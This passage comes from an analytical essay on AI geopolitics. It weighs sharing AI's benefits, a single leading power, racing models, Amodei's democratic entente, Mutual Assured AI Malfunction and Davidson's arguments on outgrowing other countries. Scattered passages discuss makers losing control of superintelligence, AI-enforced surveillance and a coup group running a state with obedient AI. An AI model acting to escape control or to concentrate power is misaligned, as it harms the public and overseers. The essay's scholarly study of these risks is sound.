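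Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that the leader ought to share advanced AI. A strict consequentialist would agree, because they think we must always bring about the best outcome we can. But the argument also works with the much weaker principle that you should do something extraordinarily good if it requires only a minor sacrifice. One objection is that building advanced AI takes huge resources and effort, so sharing it is not a minor sacrifice. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that it is minor compared with the possible benefits. Some philosophers think the absolute size of the sacrifice matters too, however large the benefit to others. In world B, giving up 5.5% of an income that has grown 396-fold looks minor by either standard.

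But rich countries have often failed to do things that would cost them little. In *One World*, a talk about his book, Singer (2002) complained that the United States gave only 0.1% of its income in foreign aid, against a United Nations target of 0.7%. In 2025 the figure was 0.09% (DW, 2026). If the leader in world B gave at that rate, the average gain would rise from 0.52 to only 0.60, and even at the UN target it would be 1.02. Real aid tends to go to poorer countries, where it does more good than in the model, and a leader could also help people unintentionally by selling them cheap medicines and machines. Still, matching world A by deliberate giving would take about sixty times the share of income the United States gives now.

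### If twice the resources are twice as good

Some people who give great weight to the far future think value could rise in proportion to resources, rather than with their logarithm, because resources can support new lives as well as improve existing ones. On their view, a second planet full of happy people is as good as the first, so twice the resources can produce twice the value.

By this measure, world B is ten times as good as world A even if the leader shares nothing, and the 5.5% transfer makes no difference because it only moves resources between people. How well the owners use those resources does matter. Suppose each unit does an amount of good $p$ in the leader's hands and $q$ in everyone else's. World A is then worth $250p + 750q$ and world B is worth $9{,}900p + 100q$, so world A is better only if the rest of the world does more than about fifteen times as much good with each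 unit as the leader does.

But world B's tenfold advantage may be temporary. If world A keeps growing and reaches the same output a century later, the delay is tiny compared with a future lasting millions of years. When the totals are equal, a wider division is preferable if the rest of the world would use its resources even slightly better than the leader. The choice then depends on which states would spend the wealth well and whether they'd avoid a catastrophe before reaching that output.

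It would be strange to apply this proportional measure to people alive now, because it implies that a thousand dollars does as much good for a billionaire as for a farmer in Malawi. But one could value resources logarithmically for living people and proportionally for populations that don't exist yet. Someone who did this could care a lot about how resources are shared this century and hardly at all about who owned distant galaxies, as long as the owner used them well.

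### The price of self-rule

Welfare includes more than income, and self-government may be part of what makes people's lives go well. For example, 85% of Greenlanders told the polling firm Verian in January 2025 that they didn't want to leave the Danish Realm and join the United States, and 6% said they did, according to *Opinion poll Greenland 2025* (2025). To Vima's *Trump administration considers paying Greenlanders to join U.S* cites a Reuters report that, a year later, American officials discussed paying Greenlanders between $10,000 and $100,000 each to secede and perhaps join the United States. Local politicians rejected American control, according to Associated Press' *We don’t want to be Americans, we don’t want to be Danes* (2026).

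The same poll suggests that many Greenlanders weigh self-rule against income and value both. Although 56% would have voted for independence from Denmark, 45% didn't want it if it lowered their standard of living. We can't infer from these answers what anyone would accept to become American, because the poll came before the talk of payments, and leaving Denmark is different from joining the United States.

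The logarithm lets us compare income with self-rule. If a woman would need her income doubled before she agreed to give up self-rule, it is worth $\ln 2$, or 0.69, to her. People outside the leading state gain only 0.29 each from world B if the leader shares nothing. So if they also lost their self-rule in world B, most of those who value it as she does would be worse off than they are today, despite being a third richer. With the 5.5% transfer they gain 2.15 each, more than enough to make up for the loss.

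The strength of this reply depends on what welfare is. If welfare is getting what you want, Greenlanders' wish to govern themselves counts directly. If it is feeling happy, the wish counts only to the extent that people feel worse when it isn't met. Either way, self-rule counts for more when more people care about it and when they care more strongly. A defender of self-determination like Stilz would say that this gets things backwards, because people care about governing themselves for reasons other than how it makes them feel. In practice, this disagreement matters less than it seems, because a utilitarian who took the Greenlanders' wishes seriously would also leave them alone.

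### Gifts that stop

A leading state that shares its wealth this year may stop next year. International aid fell by 23.1% in real terms in 2025, the largest annual drop on record (OECD, 2026), and the people who relied on it had no vote on the cuts. The United States cut its aid by 56.9%, according to DW, and its contributions to the UN system by 87.2%, according to a separate OECD note (2026).

This raises the amount the leader would have to promise. If it promises a tenth of its output in world B and keeps its word, the average gain is about 2.80, well above world A's. If it might share nothing instead, world B does better than world A in expectation only if the leader is at least 78% likely to keep its word. Suddenly ending the sharing could also do more harm than never sharing, for instance if a country had closed its own laboratories because it trusted the leader's.

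The obvious remedy is to give other countries something the leader can't easily take back. Forethought's version of Davidson's essay suggests two ways to do this. Middle powers could invest heavily in the leading AI companies in return for guaranteed access, or the leader could train superintelligence to preserve middle powers' equal access. Shares are more secure than aid, because a government that confiscates them frightens other investors, but they still depend on the leader's courts, and poor countries such as Malawi can't afford many. Training superintelligence to preserve access would be the most reliable option if it worked, but errors in the training would also make it the most dangerous.

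Strong middle powers could be another safeguard. If their bargaining power raised the chance of the 5.5% transfer by ten percentage points, expected average log income would rise by about 0.18, as much as if everyone's income rose by 20%. Someone who cared only about global welfare would then have a good reason to keep Japan and Europe strong, as long as they bargained for people in other countries as well as their own.

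### Putting one's own citizens first

Singer thinks favouring some people is acceptable if an impartial person could approve of the practice. By this test, parents may favour their own children, because suppressing parental love has large downsides and makes children worse off. Some early Israeli kibbutzim tried to raise children communally and disapproved of special affection for one's own, but mothers crept into the nursery at night to kiss their children. Favouring one's own race fails the test, even though many people once found it natural. It has caused terrible suffering and done little good.

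Favouring compatriots is a harder case. Goodin's lifeguard analogy shows why it can be useful for each government to look after its own people, but Singer points out that the argument works only if every state has enough resources to do so. Someone in a rich country can do far more good in a place where $1,000 is three times the average annual income than at home. Goodin largely agrees, and concludes that, as things are, it is often, perhaps usually, wrong to give compatriots priority.

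David Miller thinks special duties to compatriots need no such impartial test. Miller (2005), in *Reasonable partiality towards compatriots*, argues that members of a group have special duties to each other if the group is valuable in itself, doesn't rest on injustice, and is held together partly by those duties. He thinks nations qualify because people value their national identity for its own sake and because it helps them run a democracy and pursue social justice together. The injustice condition also seems to deal with Singer's comparison to racial loyalty, at least where the group exists to keep another down. But Miller says a government must still weigh its special duties against foreigners' human rights and treat foreigners fairly.

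So Miller would let a British government work to keep Britain from falling behind even if the same effort could do somewhat more good abroad, though he would limit the means it could use. Goodin observes that governments are often bound by stricter duties not to harm foreigners than not to harm their own citizens. A government may conscript its citizens and allow factory fumes to damage their property, but international law forbids it to treat foreigners beyond its borders this way. A British minister could therefore ask British taxpayers to pay for AI defences, but she couldn't justify making a war in Asia more likely just because it improved Britain's bargaining position.

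An impartial person with money or time to give is in a different position from the minister. Suppose a philanthropist can fund a campaign for access to frontier AI either for Britain or for the poorer countries where Coefficient Giving counted 5.4 billion people, and that success in either case would double the incomes of the people it helped. Britain has about 69 million people, so if the two campaigns were equally likely to succeed, the one for poorer countries would do about 78 times as much good. She could agree that the British campaign was worthwhile and that the British government was right to want it, and still fund the other one.

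People may have a much better chance of making a difference in some places than in others. A civil servant in London might have real influence over British policy and none over whether Washington shares the benefits of AI with Malawi, so trying to strengthen Britain could be the best thing she can do even from an impartial standpoint. People already in such roles shouldn't leave them whenever the need is greater elsewhere, but those who haven't yet chosen a role should usually go where the need is greatest.

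## The case for one leading power

A leading power that shares its wealth can raise global welfare even as every other country loses power, but only if no catastrophic war or accident happens first. Some people think such disasters are more likely when many states are strong. If they're right, keeping Japan and Britain powerful could leave people everywhere worse off, including in Japan and Britain.

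### One decision-maker at the top

In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a *singleton* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy and controls the main features of its domain, such as taxes and territory.

A good singleton could solve problems that independent powers may be unable to solve. Suppose two states would both be safer if neither built swarms of armed drones. Each still has a reason to build them, because it can't be sure the other won't, and both end up poorer and in more danger. An authority above them could forbid the drones. Bostrom hopes a singleton could similarly prevent a race into space that would burn up the resources everyone was racing for. He also thinks a singleton set up in advance could stop one state from using a decisive technological lead to harm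 everybody else, which is very close to what the middle powers fear.

A singleton doesn't have to be a state. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine that enforces a few rules and otherwise stays out of sight, or even a moral code that people follow because its followers favour one another. So a reason to want a singleton isn't yet a reason to let the United States overpower Canada. An American lead might also fall well short of a singleton, since Washington can't forbid China anything China really cares about while China can destroy American cities. The defender of one leading power has to add that a dominant state is the likeliest way to get the benefits in time. That's plausible, because nobody is close to founding a world republic. (Political scientists dispute whether past periods with one dominant power had fewer wars.)

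A singleton is also the single point of failure that worries Davidson. Bostrom lists what limits the damage when one state fails today: competitors overtake it, other states intervene, its people emigrate, inventions arrive from abroad, and better-off societies show what reform could bring. East Germans, for example, could watch West German television. People under a bad singleton would have no outside society to compare with their own, although a good singleton might deliberately keep some variety.

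### Weapons that favour the attacker

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Atomic bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines a world where sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass would work just as well. Governments couldn't have kept this method secret for long, because other physicists would have found it, and governments couldn't have confiscated all the world's glass. Millions of people would have been able to destroy a city, and a few hundred of them probably would have done so.

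Nick Bostrom's *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation here means harm at least as bad as killing 15% of the world's people, or more than halving world output for over a decade. In the semi-anarchic condition, states can't watch their citizens closely enough to stop every small group from doing something terrible, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom considers the hypothesis an open question, but he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it's false.

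The danger can also come from governments. If someone invented an easy way to find nuclear submarines, the side that struck first might survive and the other would be destroyed, so neither would dare to wait in a crisis. Bostrom thinks only strong global governance could reliably deal with a danger like this. Stopping dangerous individuals would require extraordinarily thorough policing. He imagines everyone wearing a camera and microphone that AI monitors. If this cost $140 a person each year, it would take less than 1% of world output. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single state that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger everyone, even if it refused in order to protect their privacy.

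Strong middle powers are a problem here because they can refuse the monitoring. If Germany's constitutional court struck it down, a weak Germany would have to give way to the United States, but a strong one could hold out, and the fatal virus might come from there. Bostrom says that, as far as this argument goes, a superpower dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone in an emergency would be satisfactory in theory. He adds that there may be no time to create such an authority once the danger is visible. He gives no overall verdict and deliberately says almost nothing about the drawbacks. One drawback is that a Germany too weak to refuse necessary monitoring would also be too weak to refuse monitoring that only kept a government in power.

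The number of states also matters less than it seems. Suppose, with invented figures, that twenty states have all the world's biological laboratories. Nineteen of them each have a 0.5% chance of releasing a lethal virus in the next decade, and the last has a 10% chance. One failure is enough for a disaster, so the risk is $1 - 0.995^{19} \times 0.9$, or about 18%. If one power took over all the laboratories and ran them as carefully as the nineteen did, the risk would fall to about 9.5%. It would fall just as far if the careless state matched the other nineteen and all twenty stayed independent. And if the single power were slightly less careful than the nineteen, with a 1% chance in each of the twenty places, the risk would be 18% again. Unified control helps by raising standards where they are lowest, and there's no particular reason to think they are lowest in middle powers such as Japan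 or Canada.

Nine states have nuclear weapons, but as far as anyone knows no terrorist group has ever had one, partly because even bitter rivals with no ruler above them wanted to stop the weapons spreading. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want states to keep advanced chips and dangerous AI models away from terrorists, as they do with uranium. They think AI often favours attackers, since a new virus spreads faster than anyone can develop a cure, and power grids often run software with flaws that nobody has fixed for years. Such controls would work less well for a weapon that anyone could make from glass and metal. The same nuclear rivals also built up some 70,000 warheads between them and never agreed to get rid of the danger. So the case for unified control is stronger for weapons that governments want for themselves than for weapons that every government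 wants to keep from terrorists.

### Kant's "soulless despotism"

Immanuel Kant considered a similar choice in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). He thought that independent states are in a condition of war even when nobody is fighting, but he still preferred this to a single power absorbing the others into a universal monarchy. He argued that laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, and that the result is a "soulless despotism" that destroys the seeds of good and then collapses into anarchy. Rawls said he was following Kant when he predicted that a world government would be either a global despotism or a fragile empire torn by civil strife.

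But in the same essay Kant says that reason requires states to give up their lawless freedom and form a world republic. He offers a voluntary league (the one Wood rejects) as a substitute, because states don't want the republic. Scholars have argued ever since about whether he opposed a world state altogether. Pauline Kleingeld thinks he opposed only a monarchy created by one state absorbing the others, and that his long-run ideal was a federation that states join freely and that can enforce its laws. On either reading he would condemn the United States for overpowering Canada, but the readings differ on whether he would object to such a federation if Canada chose to join it.

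Kant's prediction of collapse may not apply to a state with advanced AI. An eighteenth-century emperor had to wait weeks for news from a distant province and rely on officials who might ignore him. If AI did the officials' work, laws could be as strong at the edge of an empire as in its capital. Bostrom thinks surveillance and other security technologies might make a singleton permanently stable. A despotism would then never lapse into anarchy, which would be terrible if its ruler were a tyrant. But Kant's complaint that laws weaken with distance would not apply to a decent world government. His argument is a better reason to fear a world ruler nobody can remove than to think that a very large state must govern badly.

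### The race to build it first

Another danger is that rivals skip precautions in order to be the first to build very powerful AI. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) describe this with a simple model in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each of $n$ teams has an ability $c$, a random number between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is $c - s$, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works as intended with probability equal to the winning team's $s$, and otherwise causes a disaster.

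A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at $1 - e$, where $e$ is the *enmity* between teams. If $e = 0$, it doesn't care who wins, and if $e = 1$, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number $\mu$ measures how much ability matters compared with risk-taking. When $\mu$ is large, taking risks does little to help an unskilled team catch up with a skilled one.

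Suppose first that no team knows anyone's ability, even its own, and all choose the same safety level $s$. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Each extra win is worth $se$ to it, because it gets $s$ where it would otherwise have got $s(1-e)$. But it would have won one time in $n$ anyway, and those wins are now less safe, which costs it $\varepsilon/n$. The teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the cost:

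$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \quad\text{so}\quad s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

If this is more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. Otherwise, doubling either the number of teams or their enmity halves the safety they choose.

When everyone knows everyone's ability, the ablest team always wins, but how safe it can be depends on its lead over the runner-up, $\Delta$. The runner-up can overtake the leader only by being less safe by more than $\Delta$. If the leader's safety is $s$, the runner-up gets at most $s - \Delta$ from overtaking and $s(1-e)$ from letting the leader win. The leader's safety can therefore reach $s = \Delta/e$ before the runner-up prefers to overtake. With a lead of 0.2 over a bitter enemy ($e = 1$), the leader's safety is only 0.2, and there's an 80% chance of disaster. If enmity is half as great, the leader's safety doubles to 0.4.

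In an intermediate case, each team knows only its own ability $x$ and chooses a safety level of $x/(en - e + 1)$, capped at 1. When ability and safety count equally in the race ($\mu = 1$), the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give the following chances of disaster.

| What teams know | 2 teams, $e=1$ | 5 teams, $e=1$ | 2 teams, $e=0.5$ | 5 teams, $e=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
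| Only their own ability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's ability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Throughout the table, risk rises with the number of teams and the enmity between them. Risk is lowest when teams don't know anyone's ability, including their own, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. But extra teams can make the race safer if each team knows only its own ability and ability matters a great deal. With $\mu = 6$ and $e = 0.5$, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%, because only weak teams skimp on safety and the best of five is rarely weak. In general, though, Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust between teams and encouraging them to merge.

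If Britain and Japan fell behind, the United States would gain no extra time for precautions, because it would still be racing China, and several American companies would still be racing each other. The model seems to support a single leader, since a team with no rivals would have no reason to hurry, but when abilities are public, the leader's safety depends on its margin over its *nearest* rival.

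The percentages aren't forecasts, since nobody knows the real value of $\mu$. The model also assumes that any team can make its AI completely safe by going slowly. If nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe, a lone leader could take its time and still fail. The model leaves out inspections, treaties and every other way for rivals to restrain one another.

### Extra risk for a larger share

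A commenter on Davidson's essay thought the main obstacle to a good future was working out how to align a superintelligence at all, and argued that it would be pointless to raise the risk of a misaligned one to give some nations a larger share of the future. This seems right if shares are all that's at stake. An extra 0.1% chance that everyone dies means about 8 million expected deaths, some 69,000 of them British. Few Britons would accept that to keep their country's share of world output at 3%.

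It doesn't follow that strong middle powers are never worth any extra risk. Let $r$ be the chance of an AI catastrophe without them, $\delta$ the extra chance they create, and $g$ the proportion by which they improve the future if there's no catastrophe. They are worth having if

$$(1 - r - \delta)(1 + g) > 1 - r, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad g > \frac{\delta}{1 - r - \delta}$$

With $r$ at 10% and $\delta$ at one percentage point, they would have to make the future about 1.1% better. If they only take wealth that Americans would have used equally well, $g$ is zero and no extra risk is acceptable. But if they reduce the chance of a lasting worldwide tyranny by two percentage points in a future without a catastrophe, and life under that tyranny would be worth almost nothing, then $g$ is at least 2%, which is more than they need. So the commenter's objection is strong against people who mind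 relative decline for its own sake, but much weaker against those who fear one state ruling everybody.

A lot then depends on how much risk the middle powers would add. Davidson's plan adds no new team to the race, because he advises them against developing frontier AI. (The joint model that Leicht would ideally have them build would add one.) But Davidson's plan could still make the race more dangerous. American AI companies would presumably use some of the money and data centres it offers them to go faster, and if middle powers carried out the threat to supply China instead, the American lead could shrink. In the model of the race, cutting the lead over a bitter enemy from 0.4 to 0.2 raises the chance of disaster from 60% to 80%. Japan might never need to supply China, but it would have to be willing to.

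Another part of the plan might make the race safer. If any superintelligence would refuse to crush other countries, a state that loses the race has less to fear, which reduces hostility and lets everyone be more careful. But this would make the race between the United States and China safer only if each believed that the other's AI would spare it too, so a promise that covered only the middle powers wouldn't help much.

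Alerting middle powers could also bring superintelligence sooner, as Davidson fears, if an alarmed government ignored his advice and started its own project. The effect would probably be small. Countries other than the United States and China had about a tenth of the world's AI computing power in May 2025. If they all doubled their computing power and used it for frontier AI, the world total would grow by a tenth. Hendrycks and colleagues report that investment in AI training has doubled every year for nearly a decade, and at that pace, growing by a tenth takes about seven weeks. The middle powers could speed up development more by investing in the leading American companies or by frightening the US government into moving faster.

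They are also hard to keep uninformed now. In *AI slow down*, Kumari (2026) says that the incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, and Anthropic's Mythos model, showed the need for stronger testing and safeguards. Alarm can also make governments want limits on AI, as it did for the leaders who called for mandatory testing in September 2026. Their response probably depends on what they hear. A minister who learns only that AI brings power will want more of it, but one who also learns that its makers may lose control of it has a reason to ask them to slow down.

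### Letting the democracies lead

Some people who want a clear leader want it to be a group of democracies. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described such a group, which he called an "entente", in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. The democracies would gain a clear lead, perhaps only a temporary one, by securing their chip supply, expanding their AI quickly and limiting their adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. They would use this lead to achieve military superiority, but also offer the benefits of AI to more and more countries in return for support, until even their adversaries did better by accepting the offer than by competing. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) quotes his hope that this could lead to an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union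 fell.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a similar case in *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He thought a lead of only months might be decisive if AI began to improve itself very quickly. He proposed that the United States offer China a deal once it was clear that the United States would win. The United States would promise not to interfere in Chinese affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of AI if China accepted rules on safety and proliferation. He also wanted the lead to be large enough that the United States could give up part of it to make its AI safe. The racing model follows the same reasoning, since a team with a bigger lead can be more careful.

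Both plans need middle powers as partners. An entente can't secure its chips without the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Aschenbrenner wanted a close alliance that included Britain, the home of Google DeepMind, and compared it to the Quebec Agreement of 1943, under which Britain and the United States worked on the atomic bomb together. So someone can want one side to be clearly ahead and also want Japan to be strong. But a partner may still be dependent. In 1946 Congress ended most nuclear cooperation with Britain, and the British had to build their own bomb. An entente would protect its members from China, but not necessarily from the United States. India and other countries outside the inner circle could only accept or refuse the entente's terms.

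The physicist Max Tegmark called the entente a delusion in October 2024, because it assumes that whoever wins the race can control what it has built. If nobody can, the United States and China will both lose by racing. He thought each country should instead build only AI tools that it can control, under binding safety standards, and that each would have a self-interested reason to do so. Amadori and colleagues find that experts more widely are also divided over control. Those who expect the first country with superintelligence to dominate the world largely agree with those who expect superintelligence to wipe out humanity about how fast AI will advance, but they disagree about whether its makers can keep control of it. If they can't, a lead for the democracies is no use. But if control is possible and takes time to achieve, a lead could provide some of that time.

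Amodei has become more cautious, including about democracies. In an essay of January 2026, he argued that they should use AI for defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. Later that year, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he warned that an army of drones might obey unlawful orders that trained soldiers would be more likely to refuse, and he wanted courts and legislatures to oversee autonomous weapons. This is a serious difficulty for the entente, because its merits depend on how its strongest member is governed.

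In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that AI companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Kumari describes his three steps: independent evaluators inside the companies, coordination among AI companies in democratic countries, and eventually global coordination. But Amodei still thinks the democracies must stay ahead of China. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, a reply in a newsletter about AI and education, objects that Amodei doesn't explain how a slightly better model leads to military domination, when factories, energy and alliances matter too. Bauschard also questions the assumption that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of those.

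Whether the democracies can slow down and stay ahead depends on how secure their lead is. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's advantage lies more in having about nine times China's AI computing power than in its research lead of a few months. As AI does more of the research, extra computing power increasingly means extra researchers. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind, and would be thirteen or fourteen months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to learn from. ChinaTalk expects some kinds of slowdown to use up part of the lead, but probably not all of it.

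These estimates affect how much risk the middle powers should take. The United States leads partly because China is short of chips, and Dutch and Japanese companies make some of the machines China would need to produce its own. If the Netherlands and Japan are reliable partners, they can make it safer for the United States to slow down, but if they keep open the option of supplying China, as Davidson suggests, they give American leaders a reason to hurry.

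### Rivals who can stop each other

Even if one leading power would be safe to live under, a state's attempt to become one could start a war. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that other states would see a bid to monopolise superintelligence as a threat to their survival and sabotage it before it succeeded. If it did succeed, they would be at the winner's mercy, and if its makers lost control of the AI, everyone might die. The sabotage would start with spying and covert interference and move on, if necessary, to open cyberattacks or strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction that restrained the nuclear powers, and hope the threat alone will stop states from making such a bid.

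The idea of striking first has precedents. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Bostrom accepted that creating a singleton by force is dangerous when its opponents are strong, but added that trying to prevent one can also be dangerous.

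A defender of one leading power could fairly point to weaknesses in deterrence. Everyone can recognise a nuclear explosion, but a data centre that is training a dangerous AI may look much like one that answers customers' emails. States would have to rely on inspections and spies to tell the difference. In the racing model, learning about a rival's ability can make a team more reckless, because its only possible response is to go faster. States that can inspect and sabotage each other have other options, but they can also make mistakes. Hendrycks and colleagues also don't intend the standoff to last for decades.

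Middle powers could take part in this kind of deterrence. Davidson suggests that they might one day demand kill switches on American data centres, so that they could respond if Washington withdrew their access to AI. If Japan held a switch, it could stop a reckless American project that China didn't know about or didn't dare attack. It could also start a war between allies by acting on a false report. Each additional country with a switch increases the risk of a mistake but adds less protection than the one before, because the others can already stop most of the projects it could stop. A middle power's switch would be most useful if the United States and China had agreed to leave each other alone and divide up everyone else, since neither would then have much reason to stop the other.

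## How far a leading AI state could pull ahead

If other countries can copy American AI within a few months and run it cheaply, Japan and Canada will probably keep most of their wealth and independence even if no one campaigns for it. If other countries can't, Japan and Canada may face a state strong enough to take over their affairs. So how much good anyone can do by helping the middle powers depends heavily on *diffusion*, the spread of a technology from its developers to others by sale, copying or theft.

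Buying AI from the leading state protects a country less than being able to copy it. A German factory that rents American AI may earn as much as an American factory, but Germany still depends on the United States. Fast diffusion would by itself nearly prevent a leading state from overpowering the middle powers, but only if the ability to build AI also spread.

### Growth that speeds up

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson asked whether one country could come to produce almost everything without attacking anybody. He called the essay speculative and tentative.

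Countries have recently doubled their output about every 30 years. If two countries grow at the same percentage rate, the ratio between them stays the same, so an American economy eight times the size of Britain's would still be eight times its size in a century. Davidson thinks this could change with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do all the intellectual work people do, once robots can do the physical work as well. An economy could then use its output to build more workers, who would produce more output, which would build more workers. Growth would keep getting faster. (Davidson notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.)

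He illustrates this with the formula

$$Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1 - kY_0t}$$

where $Y_0$ is a country's starting output and $k$ sets how strongly size raises growth. The growth rate at any moment is $kY$, so a country with twice the output grows twice as fast. With $k = 0.01$, time in years, and starting sizes of 8 and 1, the larger country begins by growing at 8% a year and the smaller one at 1%.

| Year | Leader | Follower | Ratio | Leader's share of joint output |
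|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 1 | 8 | 88.9% |
| 10 | 40 | 1.11 | 36 | 97.3% |
| 12 | 200 | 1.14 | 176 | 99.4% |

The follower is on the same curve as the leader, but it won't reach the leader's starting size for 87.5 years. The formula gives the leader infinite output after 12.5 years, so the formula must stop applying before then. Davidson thinks it could hold long enough for one country's share of output to approach 100%. He thinks this could happen if output doubled every couple of years, and he finds it plausible that the number of factories and machines could eventually double within weeks.

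The formula treats each country as isolated, which real countries aren't. Singapore is tiny but has grown faster than most large countries, because it could use foreign inventions and sell to foreign customers.

### Trade and supply chains

Countries that trade with each other grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it cut itself off, the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to leave the rest behind, though a small majority is enough. With the same $k$, if a bloc that starts at 6 refuses to trade with one that starts at 4, it is 13.5 times as large as the other after 16 years.

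Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Davidson estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The American share is already a quarter, so it can't literally grow eightfold. But if the ratio of American output to everyone else's rose eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3, the share would be 73%, which is close to his figure. Britain is a rather weak precedent for the United States, because it started from a far smaller share and never came near half. Davidson thinks China could also pass half of world output, especially if superintelligence requires a huge industrial build-out. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

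But no country is self-sufficient. If the United States stopped trading tomorrow, it would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about chipmaking machines. Davidson imagines that a sudden break might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. If the United States had produced more than half of world output before the break, it still would afterward, and if output were doubling every year, it would recover in about 19 months. He thinks it more likely that the United States would withdraw gradually, or use the threat of a break to get trade terms that let it pull ahead.

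This assumes that the break would hurt everyone equally. An America with 70% of world output would lose its majority if its output fell to less than a seventh of its previous level while everyone else's fell to a third. That is conceivable if the others kept the chipmaking machines.

### Copying the leader

Davidson finds diffusion the most convincing objection to his argument. The leader has to make difficult discoveries, which everyone else can then copy. Japan and China both grew much faster than the United States for decades by adopting technology that already existed. AI seems easy to copy too. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving American training methods. Davidson thinks OpenAI made similar systems much easier to reproduce when it announced its o1 model with a graph of how performance rose with computing power. A company that sells access to its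 AI also lets rivals train their own models on the AI's answers, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart to see how it works.

Copying greatly narrows the gap in the table's example. If the smaller country always produces an eighth of what the leader produced a year earlier, the leader is 24 times as large after 12 years, instead of 176 times. If the delay is only a month, the leader is 9.3 times as large, hardly more than at the start.

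Davidson also gives a reason to expect advanced AI to spread by default. AI that can think still needs factories, raw materials and people to do physical work, and most of these are outside the United States. American companies would earn more by having their AI tell German workers how to build robots in German factories than by using it only at home. Those robots would then build more robots in Germany. If several American companies competed to sell the AI, the German firms might keep most of the profit, whereas a single company might take it by charging a monopoly price. American companies could also use their profits to buy the factories, or instruct their AI not to help foreigners copy anything. Davidson leaves open how well these measures would work.

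To stop diffusion, the US government would have to block many sales its own companies want to make. This would make Americans poorer in the short run to raise their country's share of world output later, and Davidson thinks many Americans would object to excluding other democracies. He can imagine two groups trying anyway. A small group that had seized power in a coup might want dominance for its own sake, and could use obedient AI to run the government. Or the United States and its allies might extend their chip export controls to outgrow authoritarian countries.

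### A precedent, and the sun

Allies who joined such a bloc would have reason to worry that some members would later outgrow the others. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the world economy. Once 51 of them have outgrown the other 49, 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join. Davidson replies that a shared ideology could hold the bloc together, or that AI might help its members make promises they couldn't break. If the leader is a single country, its government can stop any part of it from splitting off.

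The last reply is no comfort to Japan. The United States and its allies produce just over half the world's output, and the United States alone produces about half of that. It would therefore be well placed to repeat the process against its own allies.

Davidson separately argues that claiming resources in space could make a temporary lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that could collect the rest might increase its output enormously. Without new resources, a country with 90% of world output would eventually run out of technology to discover, and the others would catch up. If each country claimed a part of the solar system in proportion to its economy, their shares of world output wouldn't change, but the others could no longer catch up because the leader would hold 90% of the resources. And if whoever gets to space first can take nearly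 everything, a country with 60% of world output might end up with more than 90%.

Middle powers have a fairer claim to the sun's energy than to the profits of American companies, because nobody made the sun. A rule like Pogge's resources tax would give everyone a share.

### Does "by default" fit the earlier argument?

In 2025, Davidson thought the leader could probably outgrow everyone else, but only with a concerted effort to block diffusion. He didn't know whether anyone would make that effort, and was "pretty unsure" whether the United States or its bloc would pass 90% of world output. In Forethought's version of his 2026 essay, he starts from the much firmer prediction that superintelligence will make the United States economically dominant, giving 99% of world output as an example, and says that middle powers will be left behind "by default".

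The two essays are consistent if middle powers lose access to frontier AI by default. The later essay treats that access as under threat, and repeats the point about factories to argue that access alone might keep middle powers economically relevant indefinitely. On this reading, a country can fall behind without anyone seeking economic dominance, because Washington restricts AI for security reasons, as it did briefly in June 2026, and the country has done nothing to prevent it.

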